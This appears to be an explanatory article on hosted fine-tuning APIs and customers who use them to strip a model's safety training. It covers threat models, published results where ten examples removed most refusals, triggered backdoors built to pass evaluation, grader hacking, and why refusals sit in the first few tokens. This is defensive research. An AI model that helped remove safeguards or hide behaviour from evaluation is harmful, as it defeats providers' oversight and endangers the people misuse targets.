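# Fine-Tuning API Customers as Adversaries: Malicious Training of Hosted Models

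## How a hosted fine-tuning service works and who controls each step

Hosted fine-tuning is a commercial service in which a provider trains a private version of its AI model on data that a customer uploads. The provider keeps the trained model on its own machines and gives the customer access to it. Businesses buy the service to get, for example, a support assistant that writes in the house style or a model that always returns its answers in a fixed format. A malicious customer uses access to the trained model to obtain behavior the provider forbids, such as help with fraud or violence.

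A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model without permission. Providers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of most of their models secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies.

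The base model is the model that the provider offers before the customer's training. Researchers often use the phrase for a model that has had no training in conversation, but on a fine-tuning service it means the finished product, including its safety training. Safety training is the provider's training that makes a model decline harmful requests, and a reply in which the model declines is a refusal. Like the rest of training, safety training adjusts the model's weights. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, with no separate protection, and anyone who can have the model trained further can change it.

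### From upload to use

OpenAI's documentation for its fine-tuning service shows the steps of a job. OpenAI closed the service to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from all users on January 6, 2027.

The customer first writes a file in which each line is one example conversation, with a request and the reply the customer wants. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises customers to start with 50 good ones. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, sets the same minimum but says in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's replies. That is probably true for a new skill or style, and in 2023 researchers tested whether it is also true for refusals.

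After uploading the file, the customer creates a job by naming a base model, the file and a training method. The starting model can also be one the customer has already fine-tuned, so training can proceed in rounds. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer may also set the number of epochs (full passes through the file), the batch size (examples per update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is), or leave these on automatic. A file of 50 examples in batches of five, run for three epochs, gives 30 updates.

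The provider's machines screen the file and then train the model, which takes minutes or hours. In OpenAI's sample record, a job on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, finished about fifteen minutes after the customer created it. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. Checkpoints exist because a model can improve early and then start memorizing the file. They also add to the provider's work, because a customer can send requests to any of the three and each needs its own safety test.

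When the job succeeds and the model passes the provider's checks, the customer receives an identifier that starts with "ft:" and contains the base model's name. The customer uses this identifier in place of the base model's name in an ordinary request. The provider keeps the weights throughout and handles inference, which means running the trained model, on its own machines before returning the reply.

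OpenAI promises that other customers can't use a customer's custom model, but the customer can build a public product on it. People who use that product may know nothing about how the model was trained. Microsoft adds a control within the customer's organization by letting staff with an ordinary user role train a model but allowing only those with an owner role to deploy it.

### What supervised training does to the weights

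OpenAI's default method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and desired replies. The training program needs a single number for how far the model currently is from producing those replies, and the standard choice is the average negative log-probability of the desired replies:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

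$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the request in example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of the desired reply, and $T$ for the number of reply tokens in the whole file. Suppose a desired reply has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average to a loss of about 1.03. If training raises the probabilities to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.26. Most of that drop comes from the token that started with the lowest probability.

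Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. In each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss. It then works backward to find how much a small increase in each weight it is allowed to change would raise or lower the loss. It moves each of those weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the desired replies in the batch slightly more probable.

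The loss formula has no term for whether a desired reply is true, lawful or kind, so it treats a reply that the provider forbids the same way as a polite answer about a late parcel. If safety training has made the forbidden reply improbable, its tokens start with a high loss, and the early training steps tend to strongly counteract whatever made them improbable.

A model uses the same weights to compute every reply, so a training step that raises the probability of a few chosen replies also changes the replies to requests that aren't in the file. Customization depends on this spillover, because a customer who supplies 50 well-handled complaints wants the model to handle new complaints well too. The spillover also means that a small file can change how a model treats harmful requests in general, and that reading the file is not enough to determine what the trained model will do.

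The progress figures that Microsoft shows customers include the training loss and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Both can look excellent on a job that the provider would want to stop, because they compare the model only with the customer's own file. Customers also have some control over what counts in the loss. On Microsoft's service, they can remove a reply from training by giving it a weight of zero.

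OpenAI and Microsoft offer a related method, direct preference optimization. The customer supplies a preferred and a rejected reply to the same request, and training teaches the model to favor the preferred one. OpenAI lets the customer set a number, beta, that controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model.

### Adapters, and why other customers' models stay as they were

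Retraining all of a model's weights would require the provider to store and run a complete copy for every customer. In *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, Edward Hu and colleagues instead froze the original weights and trained small additional matrices, which together form an adapter. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

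A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the adapted version as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the size of the change. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and this is where the saving comes from. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices of a rank-8 adapter for it have 65,536 between them, or 256 times fewer. Training usually begins with $B$ at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so that the model at first behaves exactly like the base model and every difference that appears later comes from the customer's data.

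For inference, the provider can merge the adapter into a copy of the base weights. It can also keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply each customer's adapter only to that customer's requests. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system that does this for thousands of adapters at once.

Microsoft states that it fine-tunes with low-rank adaptation, while OpenAI says only that it uses the customer's data to update the model's weights. Either way, the job changes only an adapter or a private copy, and the base model that other customers use stays the same. A malicious customer therefore ends up with their own harmful model, which can harm other people only if the customer acts on its replies or gives them access to it.

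A customer's fine-tuning job could affect the provider's other models only indirectly, through its data. OpenAI does not train its own models on API customers' data by default, but it offers cheaper inference to customers who agree to share their fine-tuning data. Anything harmful in that data could reach other customers only if OpenAI later chose to train on it.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning and the customer's grader

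In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader instead of desired replies. The grader is a procedure that gives each reply a number, normally between 0 and 1. The customer also uploads requests and any reference facts needed for scoring. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform samples several replies to each request from the model in training, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

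OpenAI calls this a policy-gradient update without publishing the exact algorithm. In its simplest textbook form, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ a reply that the model itself produced, and $R$ the grader's score. The second factor is the one that drives supervised fine-tuning too: the change in weights that would make reply $y$ more probable. Here, however, the model writes the reply, and the score decides how strongly training reinforces it. Practical versions usually subtract an average score, so that replies below the average lose probability.

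OpenAI's *Graders* lists several types of grader, including a test for an exact string, a measure of similarity to a reference text, a Python program that the customer writes, and a second language model that scores replies according to the customer's instructions. OpenAI runs the customer's Python without network access and for at most two minutes, and it lets customers choose the scoring model only from a short list of its own models. Customers can also combine graders. OpenAI's example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy, with half the score for the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half for the explanation. A reply with the right verdict and an explanation worth 0.5 scores 0.75.

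Reinforcement fine-tuning has limits that affect malicious customers as well as honest ones. OpenAI warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it this way, because there is no good reply for the grader to reward. A model can also learn to exploit a flaw in the grader and score highly without doing the task, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. A provider's reviewers can find the desired behavior written out in the file for a supervised job, but the file for a reinforcement job may contain only questions, so they have to read the grader to find out which answers the customer rewards.

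OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as October 23, 2026. Microsoft supports reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and, in a private preview, for GPT-5.

### Measuring attacks and checks

Researchers mostly measure an attack's effect by the harmful-response rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In a hypothetical test where a base model answers 4 of 200 such requests and the fine-tuned version answers 150, the rate rises from 2% to 75%. The base model's rate matters as much as the fine-tuned model's, since few models refuse everything. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each depends on which requests are used and whether the judges count a vague or half-useful reply as an answer.

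Two further rates describe a provider's checks. The detection rate is the share of malicious jobs that a check flags. If a check flags 17 of 20 malicious jobs, its detection rate is 85%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs that the check flags. If the same check flags 40 of 2,000 legitimate jobs, its false positive rate is 2%.

Of the 57 flagged jobs in this invented example, 40, or about 70%, belong to customers who did nothing wrong. Malicious jobs are rare in the example, as they presumably are in practice, so even a small error rate on honest customers produces more flags than a high detection rate on dishonest ones.

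### Who controls what

The provider owns the training infrastructure and can stop a job at several points, but the customer decides what the model is trained to do. They share control of most steps listed below, and how they divide it varies by step.

| Element | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stores the base model and every fine-tuned version | Receives an identifier and no copy |
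| Training data | Sets the format and the minimum size, and screens the file | Writes or collects every example |
| Loss | Writes the formula for each method | Picks the method; on Microsoft's service, can exclude single replies |
| Grader (reinforcement fine-tuning only) | Runs it, and limits its type, running time and scoring model | Defines what earns a high score |
| Settings | Decides which base models are open to training, and supplies defaults | Picks the base model, epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier |
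| Evaluation | Tests the finished model for safety and can withhold it | Tests whether the model does the job it was meant for |
| Use | Runs inference, and ends it when the base model retires | Decides what to ask the model and who sees the replies |

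## How a malicious customer differs from the attackers in earlier threat models

A threat model describes who an attacker is, what they want and which parts of a system they can reach. In the best-known threat models for training, the owner of an AI model usually also chooses its training data. On a fine-tuning service, the provider owns the model but the customer chooses the data. Comparing this arrangement with two older ones, classical poisoning and outsourced training, makes its consequences easier to see.

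### An outsider who corrupts part of the data

Poisoning means corrupting a model's behavior through its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that writes signatures for recognizing computer worms. In 2008 another group attacked spam filters by writing spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary emails. A filter trained on these messages blocked more legitimate mail.

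The company that runs such a filter collects the messages, trains on them and wants the result to work. The attacker is a stranger who can send it email, so most of the training data stays clean. Researchers express this by giving the attacker a budget, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; G\big(\theta^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\,\in\, D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;z),\qquad |D_p|\le \varepsilon\,|D_c\cup D_p|$$

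where $D_c$ is the owner's clean data, $D_p$ the attacker's examples, $\ell(\theta;z)$ the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on example $z$, and $G$ whatever the attacker wants to maximize. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimization sits inside another. The owner's training minimizes the loss, and the attacker picks examples in anticipation of what that training will do with them. If the owner trains on 10,000 emails and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the attacker can write at most 100 of them.

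The main kinds of poisoning differ in their choice of $G$. An attacker who wants to make the model useless maximizes its error on all inputs. Others maximize its error only on a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor attacker does so only on inputs that contain a chosen signal. Some attackers have less power than the formula allows. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software determines whether it is labeled malicious.

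Many defenses also rely on a small $\varepsilon$. Since most of the data is clean, the owner can look for examples that differ from the rest, or discard any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. The owner can also split the data into, say, 100 parts, train a separate model on each and take a majority vote of their predictions. An attacker with ten poisoned examples can corrupt at most ten of those models, and so can narrow a vote of 70 to 30 to 60 to 40 at most.

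### A trainer who betrays the client

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) dropped the limit on the share of training data an attacker could poison. They argued that such a limit makes sense for models that need little computation to train, because their owners are unlikely to outsource the training. Training a large neural network, however, could take weeks on many processors, so many users paid a cloud company to do it or started from a network somebody else had trained.

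In the BadNets threat model, a client sends a trainer the design of a network and receives trained weights in return. The client does not fully trust the trainer, so it holds back some labeled examples and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, $a^*$. A malicious trainer wants the network to reach $a^*$ on these examples, which the trainer has never seen, but to give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger. To do this, the trainer may add examples to the training data, change the learning settings, or set the weights by hand.

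Gu and colleagues built a US street sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%, so a client's test would probably have missed it. They then retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs, as a client might do with a downloaded model, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

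The attack works because the client tests ordinary inputs, none of which contain the trigger. It also depends on other people, since a client has to put the network into a car and someone has to stick the note on a sign that the car will pass.

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon services that Gu and colleagues had in mind already let clients upload data for training on the company's machines, but their paper treats the client only as a possible victim. One likely reason is that a client in 2017 had little to steal, since a network trained from scratch learned roughly what was in the client's own data. Today's customer starts from a base model with abilities that the provider paid to develop and deliberately restricts, so the customer can gain by deceiving the provider.

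### A client who betrays the trainer

Hosted fine-tuning keeps the two parties of *BadNets* and reverses the suspicion. The trainer is honest and the client is not.

| | Classical poisoning | Outsourced training | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | The trainer | The customer |
| Who supplies the data | The owner, with up to a fraction ε from the attacker | The client, though the trainer can add to it | The customer, who writes or collects the whole file |
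| Who trains | The owner | The trainer | The provider |
| Who uses the model | The owner and its users | The client and its users | The customer, and anyone the customer gives access to |
| Who suffers the harm | The owner and its users | The client, its users and bystanders | People the customer targets or deceives, and the provider |
| What the attacker must get past | The owner's data cleaning and accuracy tests | The client's accuracy test | The provider's screening of the file and its post-training evaluation |

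The optimization changes accordingly:

$$\max_{D,\;h\in H}\; G\big(\theta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0,D,h),\qquad S(D)=1,\qquad E(\theta)=1$$

The base model's weights are $\theta_0$, and $D$ is the customer's entire file, plus the grader in reinforcement fine-tuning. The settings $h$, such as the number of epochs, come from a menu $H$ that the provider fixes. $S$ equals 1 if the file passes the provider's screening, and $E$ equals 1 if the trained model passes its post-training evaluation. For a customer who wants to remove refusals, $G$ could be the harmful-response rate on the requests that matter to them.

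The budget $\varepsilon$ is now 1, because the customer supplies the whole fine-tuning file. That file can still be tiny compared with the base model's training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, and fifty examples of 500 tokens each come to 25,000 tokens, about two billionths of that. This should not reassure a provider, because the loss in a supervised fine-tuning job counts only the customer's file and does not reward the model for keeping its safety training.

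Defenses that depend on an honest majority of the training data are undermined when the customer supplies the whole file. If the provider split the file into 100 parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote, the customer would have written the training data for every voter. An example that looks odd beside the rest of the file may be the most legitimate one in it. The provider therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the file, either by setting rules about what the file and the model may contain or by adding its own data during training.

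*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical threat model. Its adversary uploads data to a provider's fine-tuning service but cannot change the model's architecture, the loss function or the optimization process, so the data is the only means of attack. Real customers have slightly more control, since they also choose some of the training settings. The defenses compared in the paper grew weaker as training ran for more epochs, so researchers who test a defense at only one setting are testing it against a weaker attacker than the real one.

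An honest customer solves the same problem as a malicious one, but with a different $G$. A retailer, for example, also searches for the file and settings that give the best model for its purpose, and has to pass the provider's checks. The provider sees the file, the settings and the trained model, but can only guess at $G$.

The provider of a fine-tuning service is in a harder position than the client in *BadNets*, who knows what a right answer looks like. That client can tell whether a sign is a stop sign or an email is spam, whatever the trainer claims. On a fine-tuning service, the customer defines the right answer, and the provider often has no independent way to check it. A customer who uploads a file of fraudulent emails might be training an assistant for a fraudster or a tool that teaches bank staff to spot fraud.

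### What the customer gains and what the provider keeps

A classical poisoner often cannot test the attack on the real model, because the owner trains it later, perhaps on data the attacker has never seen. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers who lack access commonly build a substitute model, develop their poison against it and hope that it carries over. A fine-tuning customer can query the finished model and, if the result disappoints, train again from the model they already have. Each attempt costs a fee, though, and leaves another file and set of records with the provider under the customer's account.

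The customer also knows more than most poisoners but less than the trainer in *BadNets*. They know every example in the fine-tuning file and which base model they started from, but they never see the weights. This places them between a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of a system, and a black-box attacker, who has almost none.

The attack doesn't need an unwitting user either. A backdoor triggered by a street sign does nothing until someone else's car reads the sign, whereas a malicious customer can use the model as soon as it is ready. Vassilev and colleagues point out that among attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the later inputs. A customer controls both from the start and therefore doesn't need a backdoor to get harmful replies. A customer who plants one anyway may be trying to hide the behavior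 from the provider's evaluation, while the trainer in *BadNets* hid it from the client.

A customer can also build a public product on the model and use it to attack the product's users. The customer then has the role of the malicious trainer in *BadNets*. The provider ran the training, but it may know no more about the customer's intentions than the users do.

In another variant, the customer is the victim. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes adversaries who poison a dataset and publish it. A company that downloads such a dataset and uploads it for fine-tuning is in the same position as the owner in earlier threat models, whose data an outsider has corrupted. The provider may receive the same file from this company as from a malicious customer. Screening the file can reveal that it is dangerous, but to determine who is to blame, the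 provider needs other evidence, such as what the customer later asks the model.

The assumption that the owner controls the pipeline covers several powers, and a provider of hosted fine-tuning gives up only some of them. The customer chooses the data, what counts as a good reply and some of the settings, while the provider keeps the weights and the final say on release. Because the provider runs the training, it can also mix in its own examples or restrict how far the weights move, and the customer cannot prevent this through the training file or the permitted settings.

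The provider handles every request to a fine-tuned model, which is probably its greatest advantage over a company that publishes its weights. Vassilev and colleagues list measures against people who attack a model through their prompts: classifiers that read requests and replies, logs of user activity, bans, and identity checks on users or organizations. A provider can apply all of these to a fine-tuned model, even one that has lost its refusals completely. But it has to do so for as long as it serves the model, and a classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss a harm that depends on what the customer does with an ordinary-looking reply. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot impose any of these measures on people who run their own copies.

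### Where NIST, MITRE and OWASP place this attacker

Three organizations publish classifications that security teams use to decide which attacks to plan for, and NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) comes closest to naming the malicious customer. It sorts attacks on predictive systems by whether they damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker circumvents the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

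The addition matters here because an integrity attack makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives, whereas a model trained by a malicious customer does what the customer intended and violates the provider's objectives. The taxonomy's misuse category includes "fine-tuning circumvention", defined as fine-tuning to remove refusals or other safety interventions in a model.

The attacker needs what Vassilev and colleagues call model control, the ability to modify a model's weights. Their two examples are public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. Grouping these overstates the power of a fine-tuning customer, who never holds the weights. A defender who treated the two cases alike would overlook measures that are still available against the customer.

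The taxonomy also gives little detail on fine-tuning circumvention beyond a definition. Its index of attacks lists only prompt injection under misuse and gives fine-tuning circumvention no identifier. Prompting attacks and poisoning each have a section on techniques and mitigations, but fine-tuning circumvention does not. The chapter on data poisoning doesn't quite fill the gap because it concerns an attacker who controls a subset of the training data, although the glossary defines training data control as control of "some or all" of the data. A team that based its checklist on the index would miss the malicious customer. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, so a later version may correct the omission.

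MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, the catalogue that contains the entry on poisoned public datasets. The ATLAS entry that best matches a malicious customer is *Poison AI Model*, which covers adversaries who change a model's behavior by editing its weights, training it on poisoned data or fine-tuning it further. A malicious customer does the last of these, but the effects the entry describes fit less well. They are changes limited to particular topics, concepts or facts, or a general loss of performance, whereas a model that has lost its refusals may be as capable as before on every topic.

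Other parts of ATLAS assume the attacker is an intruder. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* lists two ways for corrupted data to arrive, through a compromised supplier or after the adversary has gained access to the system. A paying customer needs neither, since the service is designed to accept their data. MITRE also lists poisoned data and manipulated models among the things attackers leave behind to keep their access through restarts and password changes, whereas a customer only has to keep their account open.

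The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes poisoning among its ten main risks for applications built on large language models. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* explicitly covers the manipulation of fine-tuning data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. OWASP treats poisoning as an integrity attack, because tampering with the data harms the model's ability to predict correctly, and warns especially about data from external sources. This advice is useful to a company worried that others have tampered with its data, but a malicious customer's file contains exactly what its owner intended. The warning still applies to the provider, since every customer's file is an external source, but it doesn't help the provider tell malicious customers from the rest.

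Recent academic surveys separate the roles more clearly, though to varying degrees. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists harmful fine-tuning and poisoning as distinct attacks within one class, but describes both as injecting malicious samples into a training pipeline, without specifying who runs the pipeline or who supplies the samples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. Some slip examples into fine-tuning data, some edit weights directly, and some distribute corrupted adapters for others to download. The malicious customer fits a separate category, for attackers who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the output.

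Li and colleagues also report that studies most often assume an attacker who slips examples into training data. Much of the published evidence on defenses may therefore concern an attacker weaker than a malicious customer. A defense that works when the attacker controls 1% of a training file may fail against a customer who wrote the whole file.

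## GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023: how ten training examples removed refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. By October, researchers from three American universities and IBM had removed most of its refusals with ten training examples, for less than $0.20 (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They used OpenAI's public service as any customer would, and could change only one training setting, the number of epochs. They repeated the experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published. Microsoft's warning that ten examples barely influence a model did not apply to refusals.

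### Three kinds of training data

Qi and colleagues compared three kinds of data that a provider might receive. The openly harmful files held 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with a reply that complied. For the second kind, the researchers wrote ten conversations that had no openly harmful content but were meant to make the model more obedient. The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. For Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches models to discuss images.

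To measure the effect, the researchers wrote or collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. They took the categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, including malware, fraud, physical harm, hate and harassment, privacy violations and political campaigning. None of the requests appeared in the harmful training files, so a model could not do badly on the test by repeating memorized answers. The researchers left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis and tailored legal advice, because the base models already complied with most such requests.

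GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, scored each reply from 1 (the model declined) to 5 (the model did everything the user asked), based on the request, the provider's usage policy and a scoring guide. Qi and colleagues counted only scores of 5 toward the harmful-response rate. A reply that contained forbidden material but did not fully meet the request scored 4 and did not count, so the rates below are conservative.

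The researchers also tried a much cruder measure that doesn't use a language model as the grader. It treats a reply as an answer unless it contains one of about fifty phrases typical of refusals. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 harmful examples, the phrase check gave 90.9% and the GPT-4 judge 91.8%. After ten examples the gap was wider, at 77.0% against 88.8%. The phrase check misses some harmful replies, for instance when a model gives full instructions and then adds that following them would be illegal. Neither measure shows whether the instructions would work or how much damage they could do.

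### Rates before and after training

Each cell gives the harmful-response rate before and after fine-tuning. For the ten examples without openly harmful content, the second figure is the highest rate the researchers reached.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
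| 10 examples without openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data had its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so the two figures in each cell are comparable.

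Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples had nearly as much effect as using a hundred. On Llama, ten examples amounted to five gradient steps and raised the rate of harmful responses to 50%. Ten examples can't cover 11 categories of harmful requests in any depth, yet the model afterward answered kinds of requests it had not seen in training. In Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers concluded that the training had exposed behavior already in the model rather than teaching it anything new. They also argued that regulators should pay less attention to whether a model's weights are public.

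As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's screening flagged none of these files. Better tools could have caught the openly harmful data, since the GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. But the same judge flagged none of the ten examples without openly harmful content, and Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing that a reviewer should block. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

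The researchers also planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model answered 63.3% of the harmful test requests when they contained a chosen trigger, but only 4.2% when they didn't, so it might well have passed a post-training evaluation that lacked the trigger.

### GPT-4 a month later

In November 2023, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) reported that GPT-4, though a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, was no better at keeping its refusals after fine-tuning. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards replies people prefer and is a common part of safety training. The researchers had access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, which OpenAI did not yet sell generally, through a testing project with the company.

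The researchers fine-tuned the model on 340 examples and tested it on 59 other requests that violated OpenAI's terms of service. It gave harmful responses to 56 of them (94.9%), up from 4 (6.8%) before fine-tuning. Three of the original four were marginal cases, such as an article promoting gambling.

The rate was measured on 59 requests, so a single reply changes it by 1.7 percentage points. One of the researchers labeled the replies without knowing which model had produced them, and the count included partially harmful replies, which answered the request but advised against acting on the answer. Qi and colleagues would have excluded some of those. The 94.9% for GPT-4 and the 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore don't show which model's refusals were easier to remove. The 340 examples aren't an estimate of the minimum needed either, because that was the number left after the researchers discarded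 unsuitable ones.

Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their work would cost less than $245 in total. This included $135 for writing the requests and an estimated $63 for fine-tuning, assuming that training GPT-4 would cost thirty times as much as training GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers also measured how much ability GPT-4 lost through fine-tuning. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, compared with 69.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its results on four other benchmarks changed by at most three percentage points. GPT-4 mostly kept its abilities while losing its tendency to refuse, even though a weaker model had written the replies in the training file. It would have become less capable if it had learned to imitate that model in general.

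The fine-tuned model still refused some requests at first. Given 16 harder requests written to draw out more dangerous material, it answered ten directly and the other six only after further conversation. The base model continued to refuse even after further conversation. OpenAI responded to the findings by filtering some harmful training inputs. When the researchers tried again, the attack was harder, but their own training file still passed the filter.

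### Why so little training is enough

Qi and colleagues remarked in 2023 that safety training seemed to make only surface-level changes to a model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), three of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases. On the 330 harmful test requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Versions of both models with general text training but no safety training answered 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. Forcing each reply to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Models learn from general text training that such an opening seldom leads into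 a set of instructions. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the opening likely, without changing the rest of the model's behavior.

To check whether it does so, the researchers compared each model with and without safety training, one token at a time. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ of a reply it is

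$$D_k=\sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{pre}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ the reply up to that point and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. The model with safety training is $p_{\text{safe}}$ and the one without it is $p_{\text{pre}}$. If both assign the same probabilities, $D_k$ is zero.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The model with safety training assigns them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the other model assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.48. If, twenty tokens later, the first model assigns 0.60 and 0.40 to two possible tokens and the other assigns 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005.

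The researchers computed $D_k$ along harmful replies to the 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful reply is under way, the model with safety training continues it much as the other model would. Consistent with this, when the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful reply, the share of requests that the safety-trained models went on to answer rose from near zero to over 50%.

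Safety training plausibly has little effect beyond the start of a reply because it rarely includes replies with harmful openings. People who write example replies don't write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then change course. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it has generated itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

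This account explains why a few examples suffice. The probability of a whole reply $h$ is the probability of its first token times that of everything after it:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful reply becomes 5,000 times less likely. A malicious customer then has to restore only the first factor to make the reply as likely as before.

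Supervised fine-tuning also pushes hardest there, because the push is larger for less probable tokens. The model computes each token's probability $p$ from a score, and training pushes the target token's score up with strength $1-p$. A token with probability 0.0001 gets nearly the maximum push, and one with probability 0.9 gets a tenth of the maximum.

Qi and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from 2023. The loss and the updates were largest at the first few token positions, where the model's predictions also moved furthest from the original model's. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The best evidence that the early tokens cause the failure is that holding the first five close to the original model during training kept the rate at 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary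 training.

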